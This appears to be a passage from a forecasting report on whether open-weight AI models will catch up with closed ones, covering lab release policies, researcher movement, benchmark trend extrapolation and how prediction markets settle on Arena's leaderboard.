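| Alibaba | Kept Qwen3-Max closed (September 2025), then published Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Kept Qwen4-Max closed (November 2026) |
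| Baidu | Committed to closed models | Published ERNIE 4.5 (2025) |
| OpenAI | Kept its flagship models closed | Published gpt-oss-120b, well below its best (August 2025) |
| Thinking Machines | None | Published Inkling (July 2026) |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Published Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
| Z.ai | Published GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Published GLM-5.3 under a stricter licence (August 2026) |
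| DeepSeek | Published V4 Pro (April 2026) | Set conditions for publishing its strongest future models (December 2026) |

Meta's change in approach to releases is the most striking. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Less than two years later, the company kept Muse Spark closed. In October 2026 it released an updated version, Muse Spark 1.2, as an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not claim that the model leads Chinese ones, and the licence limits commercial use. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta wants to keep its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

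Observers sometimes get this record wrong. In July, the investor Tunguz (2026) listed Muse Spark among recent open-source releases, three months before Meta published any of the model's weights. Tunguz also listed Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the American company Thinking Machines had published on 15 July under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

In little more than a year, Alibaba has twice changed course on whether to release the weights of its largest models, the Max line. Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with downloadable weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the Qwen4-Max launch. When it came out on 3 August, it became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text on Arena, as *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) reported. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November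 without weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted this with earlier Qwen flagships, but among the Max models the open release in August was the exception.

Alibaba's decision has probably done little harm to the open-weight frontier so far. Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba reported. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, it scored 48.5, compared with 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. The loss would matter more if Moonshot also stopped releasing its weights, because fewer companies would be left to replace Moonshot.

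Alibaba still publishes small models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B, which came out in early December according to a headline accompanying TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Its name suggests that it has 35 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen4-Max. A count of Alibaba's open-weight releases could therefore keep rising even if the company never publishes another flagship. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was also weaker than the company's flagship, scoring 9 ECI points below GPT-5.

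Licence changes need to be interpreted differently, because they don't affect what a model can do. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions, and described it as "Pure Open", according to SemiAnalysis. GLM-5.3 has its own licence. KIberblick explains that it is close to MIT, except that companies that host models for others and have annual revenue of more than $10 billion must pass a Z.ai security check before any commercial use. The rule affects only the largest cloud companies, but it could disqualify GLM-5.3 from a forecasting question that requires an "open-source" licence, even though anyone can download the model.

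Governments could also end open releases. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) argues that the alarm was overblown because the proposal would automatically approve open-source technology. Removing that exemption would be a strong sign that open and closed models will diverge, since nearly all the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

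DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December, may matter more than any of these changes. It ties the publication of weights to how close a model is to the frontier. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best open-weight and closed models in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers:

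| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risks, tests without the safeguards of its hosted service, and approval by its ethics committee |
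| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines |

The strictest rules therefore apply as soon as a DeepSeek model reaches parity in one of these areas. A model could match closed ones in mathematics and avoid L3, but it may be harder to match them at coding without also matching them at hacking. Chinese AI could then catch up without open-weight AI doing so, if DeepSeek offers a frontier model only through its own service.

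Under the policy, a model in the top tier can still qualify for open release, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking in October, so a new open-weight leader would probably fall into L2 in that area for now. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full safety analyses, so outsiders will find it hard to predict what the company will release.

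DeepSeek now approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately, and its future model cards must state which risks it evaluated and why it published. If its next flagship appears as a hosted service with no date for the weights, forecasters should lower their estimates of the chance that open-weight models will match closed ones, even if the model scores well.

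## Where researchers work and where they move

Researchers' moves could give early warning of a change in capability, because labs hire researchers before releasing the models they work on, and recruits bring knowledge that their old employers never published. But no study has yet linked a measured flow of researchers to a later change in the gap between open-weight and closed models, and several well-known moves in 2025 and 2026 would have misled a forecaster.

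### Who built DeepSeek's models

One way to measure a developer's talent is to look up where the people named on its papers have studied and worked. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, did this for DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. In June 2026 they extended this to seven papers in an update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford.

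| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people in the first study with experience in the United States, 31 had spent just one year there. An open-weight developer can therefore get close to the frontier with few people who trained for long in the United States. If that is generally true, a fall in the number of researchers returning to China would not widen the gap between open and closed models much.

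The exact percentages are uncertain because OpenAlex has to work out which papers belong to which person, which is hard when many researchers share a name. The American affiliations in the 2025 study include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. One core contributor to R1 appears to have worked at the British arm of Pharmaron, a drug-research contractor. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree, although Zegart and Johnston traced several of them through foreign institutions. Visits and internships could explain part of that difference, and mistaken identity probably explains some too. Such mistakes would mostly credit people with foreign experience they don't have, so the true share of home-grown authors may be higher than 55%.

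Of the 197 people credited as authors on V3, 47 were not researchers and worked only in data annotation or in business and compliance.

Zegart and Johnston also counted citations, to test the popular claim that DeepSeek's staff were novices. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 system card. By June 2026 DeepSeek's median had risen to 681, partly because many researchers had cited its 2025 papers. Because citations rise after a successful model, they are a poor way to predict one.

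### Do researchers go home?

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them. DeepSeek's author lists can't show this, because they contain only people who ended up working with a Chinese company and omit, for example, a Chinese researcher who trained in California and stayed at Google.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) avoided the problem in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* by starting with people who were in America. They sampled 675 authors from 175 randomly chosen papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of them, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who returned to China could be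 between about 5% and 18%.

One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023, three years before it released K3. A headcount counts Yang the same as each of the other nine, at least five of whom became professors, so it can show a low rate of return and still miss a move that changes the open-weight frontier. The three years from Moonshot's founding to K3 are also much longer than most forecasting questions allow for.

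The longest series on where researchers work comes from the same conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo, compared authors from its 2019 and 2022 meetings. After MacroPolo closed, The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 meeting.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
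| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who stayed in China | About 33% | 58% | 68% |

These figures fit the shift in open-weight leadership from Meta in mid-2024 to Chinese developers since. They are much weaker evidence of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because they count only people who publish. The Economist points out that Chinese researchers may have stronger career reasons to present at NeurIPS, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive companies. When OpenAI hires a professor who then stops publishing, the American share in the table falls, even though a closed-model developer has gained a researcher.

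Other counts differ on which country is ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. The data firm Digital Science, which The Economist cites, finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures imply that the inflow a year earlier was still about 55% of its 2017 level, so about half of the drop came in the last year, too recently to have affected many released models. The decline is also an ambiguous indicator of the gap between open and closed models, because American open-weight developers recruit from the same pool as closed ones.

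### What pay can and can't show

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month and receive 14 monthly payments a year, or between $100,000 and $200,000 in total. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. It guesses that the pay gap is partly why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

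Open work can pay less within America too. In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that publishes its models' weights, code and training data, offered $159,650 for a postdoctoral job titled *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*. A postdoctoral job in biology isn't directly comparable with one at OpenAI, but the difference in pay is large.

Higher pay at closed developers can help either side. Closed developers can use it to hire away the people they want, but an open-weight developer that pays half as much can employ twice as many people for the same money. Lambert and Brand mention lower pay as one possible reason why Chinese developers seem to get more from their capital.

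Changes in researchers' pay are more informative than the level of pay, especially if the changes involve shares. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that DeepSeek wanted outside investment mainly to keep researchers whom rivals with higher valuations were trying to poach. DeepSeek was not short of cash. A forecaster could treat a successful funding round of that kind as a modest sign that the company would keep its team.

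### The moves of 2025 and 2026

Meta made the most conspicuous hires. They preceded a much stronger model but did not indicate whether Meta would publish its weights. In June 2025 the company announced the researchers for a new "superintelligence lab", and a leaked list described half of them as being from China. Ten months later it released Muse Spark, which scored about seven ECI points more than the best open-weight model of the time, and kept it closed. A forecaster could reasonably have expected the hires to strengthen the open-weight side, because Meta had built its reputation in AI on open-weight models.

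Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, and Yu Bowen, who ran post-training, resigned in early March 2026, after the coding researcher Hui Binyuan left in January, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). An investor quoted by KrASIA predicted that if the group left, Qwen could be delayed by at least six months to a year.

That forecast was testable, and it looks wrong so far. Five months later, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which became the top-ranked Chinese model for text on Arena. But the people who left may have done much of the work on it, in which case the damage would appear later. Qwen4-Max, the closed model that followed in November, was well behind Kimi K3.1 on programming tasks. This is weak evidence of damage, because Lambert thought in July that Qwen's biggest models had always been less impressive than its small ones.

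The Qwen case may also include a move from a closed developer to an open-weight team. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, thought that Lin resigned because Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but had not confirmed it. If he was right, the team gained that researcher in the same week that it lost its own leaders.

In August, Lin announced Pragmatik Labs, a new company in Shanghai. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) reported that its investors include Tencent and a fund financed by the city government. The company plans to work on digital agents, physical agents, frontier research and products. These plans don't commit it to publishing weights, so it is too early to count Lin's move as a gain or a loss for open-weight AI.

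DeepSeek's departures attracted less attention. The V4 technical report marks ten of its nearly 300 contributors, or about 3%, as former employees, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. At least five key researchers had left since mid-2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai. Xiaomi also publishes weights, so not every departure was a loss to the open-weight side. DeepSeek kept nearly everyone else but still trailed closed developers. V4 was three to six months behind the frontier according to *DeepSeek-V4*, and eight months behind according to CAISI.

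Ai2 had the clearest movement of researchers from open to closed work. *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* (Bishop, 2026) reported in May that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the team behind Ai2's Olmo language models. One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, had led Olmo and a $152 million project with Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Ai2 was still publishing new models and tools on 30 November. The departures could hurt academic research, which relies on models with published training data, but leave the gap between open-weight and closed models unchanged, because Ai2's models are much smaller than K3 and not close to the open-weight frontier.

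New companies can also release open-weight models, but they narrow the gap with closed models only if they beat the best existing open-weight developer. Thinking Machines released Inkling, whose scores Lambert described as decent but not at the frontier. He thought the company cared more about making models that customers could adapt.

### Does talent lead the gap?

Employers act as if researchers take valuable knowledge with them when they leave. When Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Alibaba's large-model team, joined ByteDance in 2024, Alibaba began arbitration under a non-compete agreement. Chinese teams are small enough for a few people to matter. Brand, who visited several of them in 2026, described groups of 200 or 300 researchers in their mid-twenties, all working on one model. Twenty experienced recruits from a closed developer would make up nearly a tenth of a team that started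 with 200.

But closed developers recruit too. Epoch AI cites researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French open-weight developer, but notes that others move the opposite way, especially from universities to rich companies. Only the net flow could change the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI also doubts that shared knowledge can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The closest figure it found is from an economics paper, where a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2 to 3% rise in a company's own market value. That effect is small, though market value is a poor proxy for model capability.

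News reports can't be used to measure the net flow of researchers, because journalists cover famous people and sudden resignations. Lin's exit made headlines around the world, but an unknown engineer with the same skills could join a team without any coverage. A count based on news would show open-weight teams losing people even if they were gaining more than they lost.

Many departures from a team may also be a result of its catching up rather than a sign that it is falling behind, because rivals try to hire from a team after it has done something impressive, as DeepSeek did with R1.

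A better measure could start from the contributor lists that developers publish with their main models. The Economist analysed 483 contributors to GPT-5, and V4's list has nearly 300. Someone would need to check each person's employer twice a year and calculate:

net flow = (moves from closed to open-weight developers − moves the other way) ÷ people on the open-weight lists

If the open-weight lists contained 1,000 people, and in six months 15 arrived from closed developers and 25 left for them, the net flow would be −1%. One developer's list is too short to give a reliable figure, because a company that loses ten people in a year could easily have lost five or 18 by chance.

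The records would have to give the month of each move, since a researcher's first paper at a new employer may come out a year later. They would also have to give each person's role, so that a head of post-training didn't count the same as a data annotator. Someone would have to check by hand for different people with the same name. As Meta's example shows, the data should also include the new employer's release plans.

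The test would then be whether developers that gained people had a smaller lag 6 to 18 months later than those that lost people, after allowing for differences in compute. Comparing developers would give an answer sooner than tracking the overall gap. Fewer than four half-years have passed since R1, but eight open-weight developers over that time would provide about 30 observations, which might be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

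## Forecasts made by extending trend lines

Data on computing budgets and hiring are too thin to give a date for parity, so forecasters who name one usually extend the trend in past benchmark scores. Two analyses did this in similar ways in the summer of 2026. Between them, they produced three forecasts: parity on 3 December 2026, parity in late 2027, and no parity at any date.

The usual method is to fit one line to the record-setting closed models and another to the record-setting open-weight ones. If the closed line now stands at C and rises by c points a year, and the open-weight line stands at O and rises by o points a year, then:

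years until the lines cross = (C − O) ÷ (o − c)

years until open-weight models reach a fixed score S = (S − O) ÷ o

Suppose the open-weight trend line is at 150 and rises by 12 points a year, while the closed line is at 158 and rises by 10. The lines cross in four years. If the closed line rises by 11 points a year, they cross in eight years, and if it rises by 12, they never cross. In all three cases, open-weight models reach 158, the closed models' current level, in eight months. Forecasts of when the lines will cross are much less reliable than forecasts of when open-weight models will reach that level, because the crossing date depends on a small difference between two uncertain slopes.

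### Two lines on two indexes

scaling01 fitted one line to Chinese models and one to American models. On the ECI the American line is steeper, so the two never cross. The second formula still gives a date for matching Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at 161:

| Line extended to 161 | Points a year | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese developers | About 8.5 | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
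| Moonshot | 13.8 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |

The slope of 8.5 is inferred from thezvi's remark that K3's preliminary score, 155.5, was exactly on the Chinese trend line. A line from that score to 161 on 7 March has a slope of 8.5.

The range for all Chinese developers is too narrow. It includes uncertainty about the position of the trend line, but not the scatter of individual models above and below it. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the score of 161, which scaling01 derived from Anthropic's in-house version of the index and gave an interval of 158 to 166. At 8.5 points a year, a true score of 158 would move the date to late October 2026, and 166 would move it to October 2027.

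None of the central dates has arrived yet. By 1 September, Epoch AI had refitted its index, which raised K3's score to 157.3, but closed models had risen too. Fable 5, which scaling01 had put at 160 and considered slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, was at 162.5. The refit therefore brought K3 closer to 161 without bringing it closer to the model that 161 represented. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, too late for the September scores, and its ECI will be the first real test of the December dates.

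In the September scores, a line through the record open-weight scores from DeepSeek's R1 to K3 rises by about 10 points a year, compared with 14 for the closed frontier, so these lines don't cross either. The open-weight line reaches Fable 5's score in May 2027. K3 is about three points above that line, so a forecast that starts from K3's own score and uses the same slope gives January 2027 instead.

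On the Artificial Analysis Index, scaling01 got a different answer, fitting S-shaped curves instead of straight lines because the index can't go above 100. The Chinese curve was 2.9 months behind the American one in July and overtakes it in late 2027, while Moonshot's curve overtakes Anthropic's in February 2027. The second forecast still looks possible, since by Willison's figures Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was only three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

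### The model due on 3 December

In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the company Doubleword, fitted a line to the backward-looking gap on the Artificial Analysis Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line, extended about six months ahead, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

A line like this is very sensitive to the latest release. On the same index, yaroslavvb measured lags of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, 2.2 for V4 Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2. The last two models came out less than two months apart. A line from V3 to V4 Pro reaches zero lag in September 2026, but one from V3 to GLM-5.2 doesn't reach it until late March 2027.

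Dborin did not take the date very seriously either, and repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks. The average gap across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The gap in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

No open-weight model had reached the frontier by 3 December. The best candidate was K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published a month earlier (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). In late November it led the other open-weight models with 46 points, against 35 for Tencent's Hy4, according to Artificial Analysis' comparison, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*. But it had trailed Opus 5.5 in October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place overall in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3.1 Pro was therefore almost certainly third at best.

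The forecast was wrong about the date but right that the gap on this index would keep shrinking. Only Opus 5.5, released in September, was ahead of K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag was one to two months. Dborin's flat line has also fit general ability well, since K3's lag on the ECI was still 4.4 to 5.3 months in the September scores.

### If catch-up times halve again

Cloutier and colleagues reported that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones has been halving. If that continues, the next catch-up will take 2.4 or 3 months, depending on which closed model marks the start of the agent era.

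If the catch-up time kept halving with each era, it would then fall to a little over a month and later to a few weeks, but open-weight models would never take the lead. The pattern also can't be used to forecast a calendar date until someone decides that a new era has begun. Cloutier and colleagues avoid plotting one continuous trend because the gap reopens at the start of each era.

If Fable 5 started a new era on 9 June 2026, the forecast implies that an open-weight model would match it between 21 August and 9 September. K3 had beaten Fable 5 by then on Cloutier and colleagues' own combination of benchmarks. On the ECI, no open-weight model was within five points of Fable 5 on 1 September, so the earlier date had passed without a match. If the new era hasn't started yet, the forecast is untested.

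### Why the dates disagree

A scale with a maximum score makes the trailing model appear to catch up even when it isn't. In June, the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Index scored 60 and the best open-weight model scored 51. If both then move equally far along the same S-shaped curve, the open-weight model will be at 86 when the closed one reaches 90. The gap shrinks from nine points to four, and straight lines through those scores would eventually cross, even though the open-weight model is still just as far behind in underlying ability.

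But this can't be the main reason for the convergence that scaling01 and Dborin found. scaling01 allowed for the ceiling, and Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of improvement than the American companies. Dborin measured the gap in months. That gap depends only on which models scored higher and when, so stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change it.

The choice of tasks affects the forecast more than the choice of curve. The Artificial Analysis Index emphasizes coding, where Dborin found the gap closing, while the ECI emphasizes harder problems. Extending the trends in the two indexes gives different dates mainly for that reason, so fitting a better curve wouldn't reconcile them.

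The Artificial Analysis Index has also changed too often to support a long line. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored four leading closed models on 1 September, then rescored them later that month after Artificial Analysis replaced some of the benchmarks:

| Model | 1 September | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

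A forecaster who added the new scores to an old chart would have seen the frontier fall by 13 points in a month. The gaps between models also changed, and Sol went from one point behind Fable 5 to three points behind. K3.1 Pro's score dropped from 55 in October to 46 in November after another revision. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses a separate Progress Index for charts of progress over time, built with the same kind of statistics as the ECI.

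Trend lines also miss breakthroughs. The closed frontier's growth rate increased from 6 ECI points per year before reasoning models to 14 afterwards. Extending the earlier trend to June 2026 would have given a top score of about 144, nearly 19 points below Fable 5's score.

A similar mistake would have produced a false forecast of parity in 2024. In Epoch AI's September scores, a line from Meta's Llama 2 70B in July 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B a year later rises by 15 points a year. The closed frontier rises by 6 points a year, so the two lines, if extended, cross in November 2024. But OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and by the end of the year the best open-weight model was almost ten points behind.

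The date of a trend break can be uncertain even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

The single-company forecasts have a different problem, selection bias. scaling01 acknowledges that Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-rising Chinese developers, whose risky bets had paid off. Their trend lines are also steep because they started from behind. In September 2025, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 was almost four points below DeepSeek's best model, so Z.ai had to improve faster than the Chinese frontier to catch up. Extending its line assumes that it will keep the same pace after it has caught up with its Chinese rivals.

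Later results show how quickly the favourites can change. By late November, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only fourth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Index. Scaling01 had drawn lines for four Chinese companies, but not for Tencent, which was second. Google's line had looked poor in July, but its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October.

### Trend lines as a default forecast

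Despite these problems, a trend line is a sensible starting point, because the lag has been fairly persistent. From 2023 to early 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Based on the trend lines, open-weight models are also very unlikely to match closed ones on the ECI by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's trend puts the closed frontier at 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. K3 is almost nine points below the bottom of that range, and at 10 points a year open-weight developers would gain only about five between mid-July and New Year. The interval is ten points wide, however, or nearly nine months of progress at the current rate, so even a well-measured trend line can't support a forecast to the month.

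Other signs should move the forecast away from this default. For example, a line through the earlier open-weight records, from R1 to GLM-5.2, predicts an ECI of about 153 for mid-July. K3 scored more than four points higher, which is about half a year of progress at the old pace. A forecaster who had known K3's size in advance would have had good reason to forecast a score above the line.

News of an unusually large open-weight training run could justify moving the forecast catch-up date several months earlier. Forecasting that open-weight models will take the lead within a year requires much stronger evidence, because they would have to improve faster than closed models once they had no more of those models' advances to copy.

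## How prediction markets word and settle questions on the gap

A prediction market's price reflects traders' views and can change as soon as they learn something new. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the top AI model at the end of the month and Anthropic 1.45%, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). The markets closest to the question of parity between open and closed models are on whether an open-source or Chinese model will reach the top. These have far fewer traders, and small differences in wording can decide who gets paid.

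### Reading a price as a probability

On Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, one-dollar contracts can cost between 1 and 99 cents, according to Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024). A price of 8 cents implies a probability of about 8%, because traders who think the chance is higher will buy and push the price up, and those who think it is lower will sell and push it down.

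Market prices are less reliable as probabilities when an event is unlikely. If "yes" is priced at 8 cents, someone certain that the event won't happen can buy "no" for 92 cents and make 8 cents, but their money may be tied up for months. If few people bother, the "yes" price stays too high. The displayed price may also be the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If those are 4 and 12 cents, the site shows 8 cents even if nobody has traded at that price.

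### How votes become scores

Nearly all these markets settle on Arena's text leaderboard. It suits an exchange because it is free, changes often and ranks the major developers' models in a single list, so the exchange can settle a contract by checking a web page at a set time. Results from private tests such as CAISI's come out irregularly and cover only a few models.

As Arena's *FAQ* explains, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Arena then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, to find the scores that best predict the votes. Leaving ties aside:

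chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, followed by the related model Argon with 1,528. An 11-point lead means voters should prefer Carbon to Argon 51.6% of the time. In January 2024, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 103 points, equivalent to winning 64% of votes. By February 2025, the lead had fallen to 23 points, or 53% of votes, according to Stanford figures in Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*.

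Voters tend to like long, heavily formatted answers. Arena's "style control" estimates how much this helps each model and removes it from the scores. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes, the method adds four features to the statistical model: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters as a relative difference:

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

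A 520-token answer therefore counts as barely longer than a 500-token one, but a 40-token answer counts as much longer than a 20-token one. Length had about eight times the effect of any other feature. With style control on, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model at the time, stayed sixth. The correction is imperfect because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as including the reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that it can't separate these from answers that are merely long.

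Arena applies style control by default, but most of the markets settle using the table without it, which rewards length and formatting.

### What the rank column adds

Arena's older ranking, called Rank (UB), accounted for each score's margin of error. A model's rank was one plus the number of models that were clearly better, meaning that the bottom of their score range was above the top of its range. In Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of the table from 22 June 2025, an open-weight DeepSeek model had 1,421 points, give or take seven. That was the fifth-highest score, but only two models were clearly better, so DeepSeek shared third place. With style control on, it shared sixth.

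A question about the top three could therefore have resolved either way that day, depending on whether its rules used the score or the rank.

LMArena later stopped showing ties in its rank column. In October 2025, its *Leaderboard Overview* ranked both a Google model with 1,451 points and an Anthropic model with 1,446 first. By 5 December, its *Text Arena* numbered models consecutively, even two that both scored 1,448, and gave the uncertainty separately as a "rank spread". A rule that counts ties for first by rank would have been much easier to satisfy in October than in December.

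### Private testing and the argument over fairness

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It examined two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

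Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher score benefits from the noise. Arena's stronger argument is that new votes after release gradually remove the advantage. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues gave much larger figures, including about 50 points for 20 versions, but these came from a simulation. Arena objected that the figures depended on how much variation the simulation assumed.

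Even Arena's lower figure, 11 points, matters to traders because it equals Carbon's lead over Argon in November. The risk is greatest when a contract settles soon after a release.

Closed models also appeared more often. Single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka. More votes give the developer more prompts to learn from, though they don't raise a score directly. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related benchmark. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain in human votes.

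The two sides' figures were closer than their dispute suggested. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of its statistics and accused the critics of reporting 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to developers. The unfairness doesn't always favour closed models, since the most extreme case of private testing was for Llama 4, an open-weight family.

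Arena has since changed several practices:

- It began to list retired models publicly in June 2025, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had in effect disappeared from voting, while only 47 were officially listed as retired.
- In July 2025 it gave less weight to votes on models that appear often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that this widened the margins of error and produced more ties.
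- In September 2025 it started marking scores as preliminary if they came from private testing, until enough new votes had arrived.

Arena did not accept the main recommendation, which was to publish every private score. Its policy from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately.

### An open-source model in the top three

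Polymarket's most relevant question was whether an open-source model would have one of the three highest Arena scores at any point by the end of 2025, with ties counting. It almost certainly resolved "yes", and early. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, shows the last trades at 99.9 cents for "yes" around the middle of 2025, so traders evidently considered the matter settled by then.

An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which nobody could download, may have settled this question about open-source AI when it reached second place on Arena in April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please voters. Arena then added the downloadable version separately.

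Another model would probably have settled the question anyway. GMT8 Press' *Qwen takes 3rd place globally* (2025) reported on 2 August that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B was third overall on Arena. But a top-three place there was a weak sign of parity, since GPT-5 was about four ECI points ahead of the Qwen model that month.

The rule also didn't say whether the weights had to be available when the model reached the top three. This could easily matter, because Arena added GLM-5.3 to the text leaderboard on 19 August 2026, nine days before Z.ai published the weights.

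### Chinese models, companies and named models

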